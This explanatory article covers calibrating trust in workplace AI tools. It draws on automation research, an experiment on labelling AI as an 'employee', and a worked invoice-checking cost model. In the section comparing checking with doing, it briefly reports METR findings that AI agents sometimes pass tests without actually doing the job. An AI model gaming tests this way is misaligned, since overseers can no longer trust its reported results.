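# Calibrating trust in AI tools at work: supervising them like new staff whose reliability must be shown

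## What it means to trust a tool the right amount

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to how reliable that system is at a given task. The idea comes from research on people who supervise machines, including pilots with autopilots, ships' officers with navigation systems, and operators in process plants. It now applies to anyone who uses an AI tool at work, such as a chatbot that drafts letters or a program that reads documents and fills in forms. These tools are often right but sometimes wrong, so the person answerable for the work has to decide how much of the output to check, and whether to check less after some months of use. That decision is hard to discuss without distinguishing a few words that people often use interchangeably.

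### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust here means a person's expectation that a tool will do a given task well. It is an attitude, and the usual way to learn about it is to ask people. This definition follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work on AI still starts from. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable to it. Both conditions matter, since someone who has already worked out an answer on paper, for example, does not need to trust a calculator to get it right.

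Reliance is the observable behaviour of acting on a tool's output. Someone who sends a draft the tool wrote or pays a bill based on its output has relied on the tool, whatever they think of it.

Verification is any step that could reveal an error in the output before someone uses it. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. One of them, a nurse, had ChatGPT write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and verified it against her hospital's diabetes guidelines. Reading it only for tone would not have verified its medical content, because bad advice can be well written.

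Trust normally increases reliance, but other factors also affect it. Lee and See place trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to behaviour, and they note that other constraints can intervene before the behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because doing so is not worth the effort. Lack of time can also lead people to use a tool they do not trust. A sales representative in the 2025 survey, who used AI to save time and had little room to ponder the result, said, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job." A colleague with the same quota might distrust the tool but still send its text unchecked to avoid missing the quota.

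In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. The students complained that AI tools made things up and were weak at mathematics, but they used them heavily because the tools were available at any hour and nobody would judge their questions. They trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them. Eight students are a small sample, and a classroom is not an office, but the interviews are enough to show that either trust or reliance can exist without the other. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, calls this kind of AI use "reliance without trust". A manager who wants to know how far a team depends on a tool should therefore look at what happens to the output rather than ask people how they feel about the tool.

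### Calibrated trust, and the cost of missing it

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is on the task. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. Calibrated trust in a poor tool is therefore low, and training that only raises everyone's confidence may do harm. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a tool that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution, and their trust would fit either tool only by luck.

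Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding failures of behaviour in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. (Writing about AI often uses the word for malicious use instead.) Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. When a person accepts or rejects a tool's outputs one at a time, misuse, or overreliance, is accepting output they should have rejected, and disuse, or underreliance, is rejecting or redoing output that was sound.

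Over-reliance is more dramatic than under-reliance. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of under-reliance, they cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers, undermining the benefit the controllers could have brought. An organisation can easily miss this kind of loss because there is no accident to investigate, only hours spent on work that a machine had done, or could have done, adequately.

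Under-reliance can also be a reasonable response to a tool's errors. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the fault was. If a fault is present in 1 reading out of 1,000, an alarm that catches every fault but also goes off on 1 in 100 sound readings will produce about ten false alarms for each true one. People who learn to ignore such an alarm will be right most of the time, but they will also ignore the true alarms. They may learn to ignore an AI tool in the same way if it marks too many documents "needs attention".

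Two forms of over-reliance come up constantly in this field. Automation complacency means monitoring a usually reliable system less than its remaining errors warrant, and it sets in when other work competes for the person's attention. Automation bias means relying on a system's advice or warnings instead of looking for the evidence oneself. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because no warning appeared (an error of omission). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on both and treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to laziness or inexperience.

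### Trust in which task, and when

A tool is rarely equally good at everything it does, so "Do you trust the tool?" is too broad a question. A program may copy the total from an invoice almost perfectly but be hopeless at judging whether the goods arrived, because the invoice doesn't contain that information. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that matches what each function of a system can do. Without it, people who see a tool do well at one task become more confident in it at another, where it hasn't been shown to be reliable.

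People do seem to make some distinction between trusting AI in general and trusting it for a particular task. Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use at work and asked whether the person had thought critically about the task or the output. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI for that task, but their general trust in such tools had no detectable relation to it. These results are self-reported and correlational, and they don't show whether the confidence was deserved. They do suggest monitoring people's confidence in AI for specific tasks, which a survey of general attitudes would miss.

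Trust also has to change over time, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. AI systems undergo regular updates, so they need continuous testing, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The work can change too, as when a new supplier sends invoices in a layout the tool has not processed before. Even if neither changes, the user may have much more evidence about the tool after a year than after a week.

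Experience with a tool may provide evidence of its reliability, but only if someone has collected it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 images of skin lesions each, together with an AI system's score for how likely each lesion was to be melanoma. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, and the researchers compared these ratings with the system's actual performance. The match did not improve steadily over the 15 cases. This is not very surprising, because the participants were not doctors, saw few cases, and did not know the correct diagnoses. A person who never learns which outputs were wrong can use a tool for years without becoming better calibrated, and can easily mistake growing familiarity for evidence that the tool is reliable.

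### The dispute over the concept

Some people in the field doubt that calibrated trust is a sound idea, or that researchers have been measuring it. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) observe that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, but studies measure them in largely the same way. For example, researchers have used the number of times a user agrees with the AI and follows its prediction as a sign of either one.

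Agreement is a poor measure of both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight of the studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither number shows whether the AI was right. If a clerk approves 100 AI drafts unread and 95 are correct, the agreement rate is 100%. Even a scoring method that accounts for correctness will count 95 of those approvals as appropriate reliance, though the clerk used no judgement.

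Ten of the 22 studies use a stricter method, in which the person decides, sees the AI's advice, then decides again. Researchers count how often someone who began wrong switches to correct advice, and how often someone who began right rejects bad advice. This isolates the ability that matters, telling good output from bad. It also requires a person to do the whole task before seeing the tool's answer, which few workplaces could do for every item. And 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so their results may not apply well to people doing their own jobs.

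Benk and Sokol's larger complaint is about the scope of calibration. They argue that it assumes someone can establish whether an output was correct, the standard of correctness doesn't change, and the goals and options are settled in advance. Decision theorists call problems that meet these conditions "small-world". Their counterexample is a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take with a storm approaching. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the tool's answer, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol consider the reply that a better formal theory of reliance would handle such cases, and answer that existing formal theories assume the payoffs are known, when in these cases they are in doubt.

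This objection seems right for questions like whom to hire or which market to enter, where a tool's advice may never turn out clearly right or wrong. It has much less force against routine work with a checkable answer, such as the amount due on an invoice, and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful there. So the objection works best as a limit on where to apply the method. If nobody can say afterwards whether an output was right, the tool has no measurable error rate on that task, and there is nothing to calibrate trust against.

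Another objection is to the word "trust" itself. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI (systems built to give reasons for their outputs), argues for keeping trust and reliance separate. It also cites philosophical arguments that "trust" does not suit technology at all. On one of these views, "trust" fits only when people attribute intentions to the AI, and "reliance" is the right word otherwise. A manager could adopt that usage and lose little, since decisions about checking can all be described in terms of reliance and error rates. But the manager would lose the ordinary word for the expectation that leads people to check less before anyone has decided that they should, and that expectation affects the quality of the work.

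### The new member of staff, and an invented example

A common way to decide how much to check an AI tool's work is to treat the tool like a new member of staff. A supervisor reads everything a newcomer produces, keeps some record of how it turns out, and gives the newcomer more responsibility as the record justifies it. This is a way to calibrate trust, since the record provides evidence of reliability and the level of responsibility sets how much to rely on the tool. Lee and See remark that among people, trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation becomes impractical. The procedure is meant to ensure that this happens only after a period of observation. How closely an AI tool resembles an employee is debatable, but the procedure is familiar and gives managers a starting point.

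In an invented example, an accounts team receives 400 supplier invoices a week. Its AI tool reads each one and drafts an approval note, which a team member can check against the invoice and the order before the firm pays. Each check costs $5 in staff time. A missed error, such as a wrong amount, costs the firm $200 on an ordinary invoice and $5,000 on a large one.

Checking every note costs 400 × $5 = $2,000 a week, even if the tool makes no mistakes. If the tool makes one error that week, on an ordinary invoice, the team has spent $2,000 to save at most $200. If the team checks nothing and the one error is on a large invoice, it saves $2,000 but loses $5,000. Either policy could be foolish, and when the tool arrives the team cannot tell which, because it does not know how often the tool will err, on which invoices, or how many of the errors a busy person would spot in $5 worth of time.

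## How far an AI tool resembles a new member of staff

Some routines that managers use with new staff would suit any unproven source of work. Others depend on facts about people that don't hold for software, so the accounts team first has to decide which routines to copy.

### The case for the comparison

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues that firms should manage agents much as they manage employees. Agents are AI systems that take actions in software, such as sending messages, as well as producing text. Fuller says companies miss much of AI's value because they have not reorganised work around it. He recommends that firms give each agent a definite role and limits on what it may do, make clear who is accountable, and evaluate its work regularly. He also wants firms to introduce agents gradually, monitor them against clear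 standards and keep people responsible for oversight and risk. He expects this to help leaders divide work between people and machines, and to make staff more willing to use agents, because the firm can present them as a solution to a specific frustration at work.

Most of this would be sensible even if AI tools were nothing like people. Defining a role means writing down what the tool is for, and until someone does that, nobody can say what counts as a mistake. For example, a team can measure the error rate of a tool told to "read the supplier, amount and due date from each invoice", but not of one told to "help with accounts payable". Boundaries limit the damage a mistake can do while nobody knows how common mistakes are, and regular evaluation produces the record that would justify checking less.

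*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined finance department that treats its software fully as an employee. The "AI employee" has a name (Heath Ledger), a job title and a monthly performance review. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts an approval memo noting any discrepancy. It can request a missing document or schedule an invoice for the next payment run on its own, but only a human manager can release the money. That restriction is what protects the firm, and it would work equally well if the software had no name.

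People who already delegate work to AI also worry about who remains responsible for it. Participants in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) stressed that teams should delegate only when they have a clear strategy for staying accountable, and one suspected a teammate of using AI without thinking about accountability. A commentary for employers in the National Law Review recommends that firms decide who will supervise an agent and how, and adopt policies stating that employees, not agents, are responsible for verifying the output. The commentary is not legally binding, but like Fuller, it borrows the part of staff management that assigns duties to people.

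### Skill at one task is weaker evidence about the next

Supervisors routinely judge from someone's work on one task how well they will do another. A clerk who has handled invoices accurately for a month will probably be careful with credit notes too, since both jobs depend on the habits of reading closely and asking when something looks odd. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to test every duty separately. People's abilities are uneven too, but a supervisor has a lifetime's experience of which human skills go together, and that experience is a poor guide to what an AI tool can do.

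In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The AI was GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time (June 2023). Their "frontier" is the boundary between tasks where AI help improves people's work and tasks where it makes the work worse. They call it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

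About half the consultants (385) did 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with access to it completed 12.2% more tasks than those without, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The other 373 worked on a business problem that combined figures with interviews, which the researchers had chosen to fall outside the frontier. Of those working without AI, 84% reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, since each had only about 120 people, but there is no sign that the training helped.

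On that outside problem, the average coherence score rose as accuracy fell, from 5.9 without AI to 6.9 with it and 7.3 with AI and training. A supervisor who judged the work by its coherence would therefore have ranked the least accurate group highest. A clear and orderly answer from a human recruit is often a sign that the person has understood the problem, so a supervisor can rely on it a little, but here it would have been misleading.

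The experiment is dated as evidence of what AI can do. Developers have replaced GPT-4 with stronger models, and a current one might well help people with the case on which GPT-4 lowered their success rate. The researchers also chose that case because it was hard for the tool, so the result doesn't show how often such cases come up in ordinary work. It is still difficult to know where the boundary of AI's abilities lies. The paper describes this frontier as expanding and changing, which means that a user's knowledge of last year's weak spots goes out of date. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, still assumes that AI's ability is uneven, and uses that assumption to predict when firms that adopt a tool because of its benchmark scores will be disappointed.

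Users carry their judgment of an AI tool's accuracy from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use what appeared to be one AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers had scripted the system's answers so that each task had its own fixed accuracy. Participants estimated that accuracy throughout and made 7,200 decisions about whether to accept the system's answer or act on their own. For every 10 points higher they rated the system's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, before seeing any of its work there.

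Once in the new task, people adjusted their expectations to what they saw, but at about half the rate implied by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose a clerk expects a tool to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen it get eight answers out of ten right. The clerk then sees ten real answers, of which five are correct. Bayes' rule pools the two sets, giving 13 correct out of 20, or 65%. A clerk who moved half as far would still expect about 72%.

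Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as rational, which seems too strict. A stronger model is often stronger at several things, so success at one task is some evidence about another, and a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 might be about right for some pairs of tasks. But a user can't tell which pairs without testing them. The user's experience may not help either, because, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* points out, once workers restrict a tool to the areas they think are safe, their experience comes only from those areas.

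If the tool reads invoice totals reliably for a month, the accounts team should reduce its checks on totals only. The team should keep separate records of how well the tool matches invoices to orders and how well it spots duplicates, even though a person who read totals well would usually be passable at both.

### Copies, corrections and replacements

A second clerk is a useful check on the first because two people tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of the same model are likely to share their faults. If one supplier prints the delivery date where most print the due date and the tool confuses the two, every copy of the tool will probably make that mistake on every invoice from that supplier.

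The difference matters most when a firm uses one AI to check another. Suppose two readers each get 2% of invoices wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of invoices, which at 400 a week is about one every six weeks. If the second reader is a copy with the same faults, both will be wrong on 2%, or eight a week. The rate for real copies should fall between these figures, since a model's output can vary between runs. A different model may be a better check, but it may still be biased. Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which several language models judged human-written text less favourably.

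Software also repeats a fault faster than a person could. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* recounts how an employee at a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails, but the instructions contained a mistake. The system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours, or over 50 a minute. The story deserves some caution because it comes from an executive whose company sells software for monitoring employees, and he did not name the retailer. Still, a new clerk making the same mistake could not have sent more than a few hundred emails in that time, and a colleague might have noticed. Managers who limit a newcomer's authority by how much harm one mistake could do should also limit how many actions an AI tool can take before someone checks them.

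AI tools also differ from new staff in how they respond to correction. A supervisor who tells a clerk once that a certain supplier quotes prices before tax can usually expect the clerk to remember, and perhaps to wonder whether other suppliers do the same. Correcting an AI tool in conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model, so repeating the correction every week may not train the tool as it would a person. The correction may last only until the conversation ends, unless the product stores it or someone adds it to the tool's standing instructions. Even then, the team has to check whether the instruction works and whether it has caused errors in reading other suppliers' invoices.

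An AI tool can change without its users noticing, whereas people usually notice when a colleague changes. The vendor can replace the model overnight while keeping the product's name and interface the same. The team's record of the tool's performance then describes a model it no longer uses, which is a reason to test again.

An AI tool is much easier to supervise than a person in one respect, because the team can test it repeatedly on past work. The team has last month's 1,600 invoices and a record of what it eventually paid on each. It can run the tool on all of them before using it on live payments, then change an instruction and run them again to see what got better or worse. A clerk would need weeks for each round and would remember some of the answers from the first. The old payments may contain mistakes that nobody caught, so any disagreement between the tool and the record needs checking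 before it counts as the tool's error. The number of cases a fair test needs depends on how rare the errors are, but testing on this scale makes up for many of the ways in which a tool is harder to supervise. Managers rely on interviews, references and probation to judge people because nothing better is available, so it would be odd to judge an AI tool on the same evidence alone.

### Who answers for a mistake

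An employee who approves a wrong payment may face an awkward meeting, lose a bonus or, if it keeps happening, be dismissed. People take care over their work partly because they expect to answer for it. An AI tool has no bonus or career to lose, and a firm cannot discipline it. One manager who spoke to Wiles and colleagues conceded that nobody would give the AI a bad performance review, yet said of its errors, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." The researchers call this an accountability wedge, a gap between who people feel is responsible and who the organisation can hold responsible.

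The National Law Review commentary puts the responsibility on the employee who deployed the agent for the task, whatever the agent's name or title. Entrepreneur reports that Wharton School researchers asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a consequential AI error. The employee using the tool, that person's manager and the firm's risk team each got about a quarter of the answers. Roughly one leader in ten blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure. If people in one firm are similarly split, each can sincerely believe that checking is someone else's job.

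There is some evidence that using AI can also shift blame onto the employee. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI can make that employee seem mainly responsible, even when this is unwarranted, and that people in lending, hiring or compliance may carry more than their share of responsibility when an outcome is contested. Both findings can be true, since a manager may feel less responsible for a draft because AI produced it, while colleagues hold the manager more responsible for the same reason. That would be particularly bad, because the blame would come after the mistake and do nothing to encourage checking beforehand.

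*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* shows how a worker can choose to rely on an AI even when the organisation loses by it. In the model, the worker either does a task by hand or passes it to the AI without checking. The organisation wants the task delegated only if it doesn't lose by it overall, after counting the AI's errors. The worker weighs the organisation's interest against the effort saved, and so delegates whenever the organisation's loss is no greater than the value the worker puts on that effort. If approving a note unread costs the firm $3 on average but spares a clerk effort that the clerk values at $4, the clerk will approve it unread, even after counting the firm's loss in full. The firm can narrow this gap between its interests and the clerk's by making the work less tedious or by giving the clerk a stake in the errors, but not by giving the AI a stake.

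### What happened when managers reviewed an "AI employee"

All of this matters more if calling a tool an employee changes how people check its work. Wiles and colleagues tested whether it does. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its staff chart or a similar chart of who does what.

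About a week later the researchers invited the managers back for an experiment. Of the 857 who took part, they analysed 813, having dropped 44 who failed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Everyone in a field received the same documents, but the introduction varied at random. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the drafts came from an employee who reported to them, either an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

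The main measure of the review was an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors) with recall (the share of all real errors that the manager flagged). If a manager flags ten passages in documents with 17 errors and seven of the flags are correct, precision is 70%, recall is 41% and F1 is 0.52. After the review, the managers could ask for another person to review the documents, and they divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

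Across the whole sample, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the tool label, and the employee label changed it by less than 0.005. Calling the drafter human made no difference to the score either.

Among managers whose employers already had AI agents on their organisation chart, the AI employee label lowered the F1 score from 0.44 to about 0.37 and raised requests for further review from 50% to about 72%. These managers also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. The human label produced no comparable fall in the quality of review, so the word "employee" alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the label matters where the organisation has made it believable.

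That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages make it seem. If 23% of the 813 managers were in this group, that is about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The estimated difference between organisations with and without AI on a chart was 8.4 points of F1, with a margin of error from about 1 to 16 points. The evidence is stronger for requests for review and weaker for accountability. The researchers report registering their outcomes in advance, but not whether they also registered this split. Organisations that put AI on a chart also differ from others in size and industry, although the researchers found that neither firm size, working in technology nor daily use of AI reproduced the pattern.

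Besides the label, the introductions also differed in length of service. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier. Managers may therefore have checked the tool more closely because it was new, as the staff comparison recommends. The human Alex had also been there for six months and managers reviewed his work no less closely, which counts against this explanation, but they might judge six months with a person differently from six months with a machine. Repeating the experiment with the same length of service for all three would settle the question.

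When asking for review carried no penalty, almost everyone asked. The figures above for extra requests come from a second question, in which managers gained three tickets for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. In the group with AI on a chart, the employee label made managers' requests match their actual performance more often, although Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site, summarises the result as an increase in "unnecessary escalation". The average manager caught well under half the errors, so asking for help was usually the right answer. The closer match therefore isn't quite a sign of good judgement, but it does mean that the requests were mostly not wasted. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles interprets the requests as managers passing the job along because they no longer saw it as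 theirs.

Press summaries have often left out the finding that the overall differences were not significant. BCG's summary of the article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, says that managers in a study of more than 1,200 identified 18% fewer errors, as if this applied to all of them. Infobae also reports weaker checking of AI employees' work as a general finding. Krass's account for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, does mention the lack of a significant overall difference.

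The March 2026 draft of the paper is marked "preliminary", and HCAMag dates a revised version to July. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese news report on a version with a new subtitle, again gives 813 managers, no significant average effect, and a relative fall of 17% in the group with AI on a chart. So the revision seems to have left the main results unchanged.

Managers found only 41% of the planted errors under the tool label, which produced no worse reviews than the others. This less publicised figure may be the most useful one for a manager. At that rate, an accounts team whose tool made eight errors a week would miss between four and five of them. In the organisations with AI on a chart, the employee label lowered the share of errors caught from 37% to about 30%, which would let through roughly one more error every two weeks. A real team checking familiar invoices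 without a 20-minute limit might do far better, but removing the employee label alone would still leave most of the missed errors undetected.

### Practices to keep, and words to drop

The *Harvard Business Review* published Fuller's advice to treat agents more like employees, and six weeks later it published an article by Kropp and colleagues advising the opposite. The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Fuller recommends practices such as setting boundaries and evaluating agents, and keeps people responsible. The experiment behind the second article varied what managers read about who had drafted the documents, and tested none of those practices. A firm can follow Fuller's list without giving the software a name or a place on the organization chart. His wording is risky because a name and a job title are the easiest parts of employment to copy, and a busy firm may stop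 there.

Firms lose little by dropping these labels. In the experiment, calling AI an employee did not make managers keener to adopt it, though about 90% were already keen, which left little room for an increase. Only about a third were comfortable with AI agents appearing on their organisation's chart. Krass quotes a manager whose firm calls its agent Kevin and discusses errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" That is a natural question about a colleague, but it leaves out the person who set up the tool and the one who approved its work.

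The accounts team should copy the parts of staff supervision that make sense for any unproven source of work. It can list the tool's tasks, keep a separate record for each, and not let the tool release payments. It should not copy the parts that rely on human nature, such as inferring good judgement from neat work, expecting a correction to last because someone explained it, or relaxing checks because the tool has been in use for six months.

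The team also needs a named person who answers for the tool's work, as Wiles recommends for every agent. That person needs the authority to stop the tool and enough time to check its work. Otherwise, they will be blamed for errors they had no real chance to prevent. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* suggests giving staff a safe way to report near misses, with responsibility treated as shared and diagnostic rather than purely punitive. An entry in the team's error log might read "the tool mistook the delivery date for the due date, and our check missed it", which records both failures so that the team can address each one.

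## Sorting the work by what an error costs and how easily it is caught

Besides keeping a separate record for each of the tool's tasks, the accounts team has to decide how closely to check each one. A clumsy phrase in an approval note does no harm, but a wrong amount costs $200 or $5,000, so checking every task equally would mean spending too much time on some and too little on others. To decide, the team needs to know how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, how soon someone would notice it, and whether checking the work takes less effort than doing it.

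### What happens after an error

The cost of an error can vary within a single task. The tool reads amounts the same way on every invoice, but a misread amount costs 25 times as much on a large invoice. The team should therefore treat reading the amounts on large invoices as a separate task.

Some errors can be undone. An overpayment to a regular supplier can usually be taken off the next bill, which takes little more than some staff time to arrange. But money paid into a fraudster's account may never come back. Checks have to come before any step that is irreversible, as releasing a payment can be.

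Errors also differ in how soon they are noticed. A supplier who is underpaid will probably complain within weeks, but one who is paid twice may say nothing until an auditor finds the duplicate. Until someone notices the error, the tool keeps repeating it. If it misreads the due date on ten invoices a week from one supplier, and the first late-payment charge arrives after five weeks, the team will have 50 errors to sort out.

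### Checking compared with doing

Suppose someone asks an AI tool to write a short program that calculates the tax on an invoice. They can run it on 20 old invoices whose correct tax they know and see within seconds whether the answers match. They can do this without knowing how to write the program themselves, and they can repeat the test after every change.

Suppose they ask the tool for a summary of the research on a medical treatment. They can check fairly quickly that the studies it cites exist and that it reports them accurately. Checking whether it left out an important study is much harder, because nothing in the summary shows that a study is missing. They would have to search the literature and read it, which is the work they wanted the tool to save them. An expert could list in advance the findings that any fair summary must include, but the list would catch only omissions of findings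 the expert already knew.

Testing code takes little effort partly because each test checks something narrow. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, mostly in software, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. An agent can also pass a test without doing the job. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary on a technology site, METR found in 2026 that on tasks that take a person more than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate when reviewed.

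The accounts team has both kinds of task. Anyone can see at a glance whether the amount in a note matches the total printed on the invoice. But to confirm that the tool hasn't missed a duplicate, someone has to redo the whole task by searching past payments for one, which may be under a different invoice number.

How hard an answer is to check also depends on who checks it. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, points out that expensive mobile data, poor connections and a lack of local reference sources all make verification harder. Users who had met unreliable or locally irrelevant output were more likely to verify what AI gave them (91.5%, against 80.8% of the others). A manager can get a realistic estimate of how long checking takes by timing the people who will do it, with the sources they have.

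### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule combines these costs. Let p be the tool's error rate on a task, d the share of errors a check catches, L the loss from a missed error, and c the cost of one check.

If nobody checks an output, the expected loss is p × L. If someone does, the team pays c and still loses L when an error escapes, which happens with probability p × (1 − d). The expected cost is then c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

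c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

and subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides leaves

c < p × d × L.

The right-hand side is the loss the check is expected to prevent. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the error rate above which checking is worthwhile, c ÷ (d × L).

For the accounts team, c is $5. If a check catches 80% of errors, checking an ordinary invoice pays when the error rate is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or about 3.1% (one error in 32). For a large invoice the threshold is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.125% (one in 800). A tool with a 1% error rate is therefore accurate enough to leave unchecked on ordinary invoices but not on large ones, where its error rate is eight times the threshold.

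Suppose that 20 of the week's 400 invoices are large and that the error rate is 1% on both kinds. Checking nothing costs an average of $1,760 a week in errors. Checking everything costs $2,352: $2,000 in staff time and $352 in missed errors. Checking only the 20 large invoices prevents most of the losses that checking everything would prevent, and costs $1,060 in total: $100 for the checks, $200 for missed errors on the large invoices and $760 for errors on the ordinary ones.

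The assumed 80% catch rate looks generous, since managers found 41% of planted errors in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. Catch rates also tend to fall as a tool's record improves. At a 40% catch rate, both thresholds double, to 6.25% and 0.25%. A worse check is a reason to check less, because a $5 check that misses most errors is poor value. If the possible loss is large, the better response is to improve the check.

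A cheaper check is worth running at a lower error rate. If a program could compare each amount with the order at a cost of two cents and catch half of the wrong amounts, it would pay for itself on ordinary invoices at any error rate above 0.02%, or one in 5,000, so the team might as well run it on every invoice.

Two small changes make the rule more accurate. L should be the loss avoided minus the cost of correcting the error the check finds, and c should include time spent investigating notes that turn out to be sound.

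### What the rule leaves out

The $200 loss on an ordinary invoice includes only the firm's own loss. A small supplier who is paid late may have to borrow to cover its wages, and that cost doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. If the supplier loses $300, including it raises L to $500 and lowers the threshold from 3.1% to 1.25%. Leaving out other people's losses is much worse in a case like the nurse's diabetes leaflet, where patients would suffer almost all of the harm from a mistake.

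Legal duties can override the calculation. If a law, regulator or contract requires a person to review every decision, a person must do so however rarely the tool errs. The calculation can then only help decide whether to do more than is required.

The rule also uses averages, so it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000 the same as a certain loss of $5. That is reasonable for a firm that pays thousands of invoices a year, but not when the possible loss would put the firm out of business.

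Finally, checks help the team estimate p, which it can't know exactly and first estimates from a trial period. Suppose the error rate on ordinary invoices is 2%. Each check costs $5 and prevents an average loss of $3.20, so under the rule the team should stop checking. But if it stops completely and an update raises the error rate to 10%, each unchecked invoice will cost it $11 more than checking would, or $4,180 a week on 380 invoices. Continuing to check 20 invoices a week costs a net $36 at the 2% rate. Those checks would find about one error every three weeks at the old rate and three every two weeks at the new one, so the team would probably notice the change within a few weeks.

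### Errors over many steps

An error on one invoice usually doesn't affect the next. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same reasoning, processing 400 invoices is a short task done 400 times. An agent that reads an invoice, requests a missing document, updates the ledger and schedules the payment is doing a longer task. Each step builds on the ones before, so a single mistake can spoil the result.

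If errors are independent and go uncorrected, a 50-step task whose steps each succeed 99% of the time will succeed about 60% of the time (0.99^50). Metavert gives the example of a 20-step task with a 95% success rate per step, which succeeds only 36% of the time. For the 50-step task to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.96% of the time.

Real agents repair some of their errors, for example by reading an error message and trying again. If an agent fixes half of its mistakes, the success rate over the 50 steps rises from about 60% to 78%.

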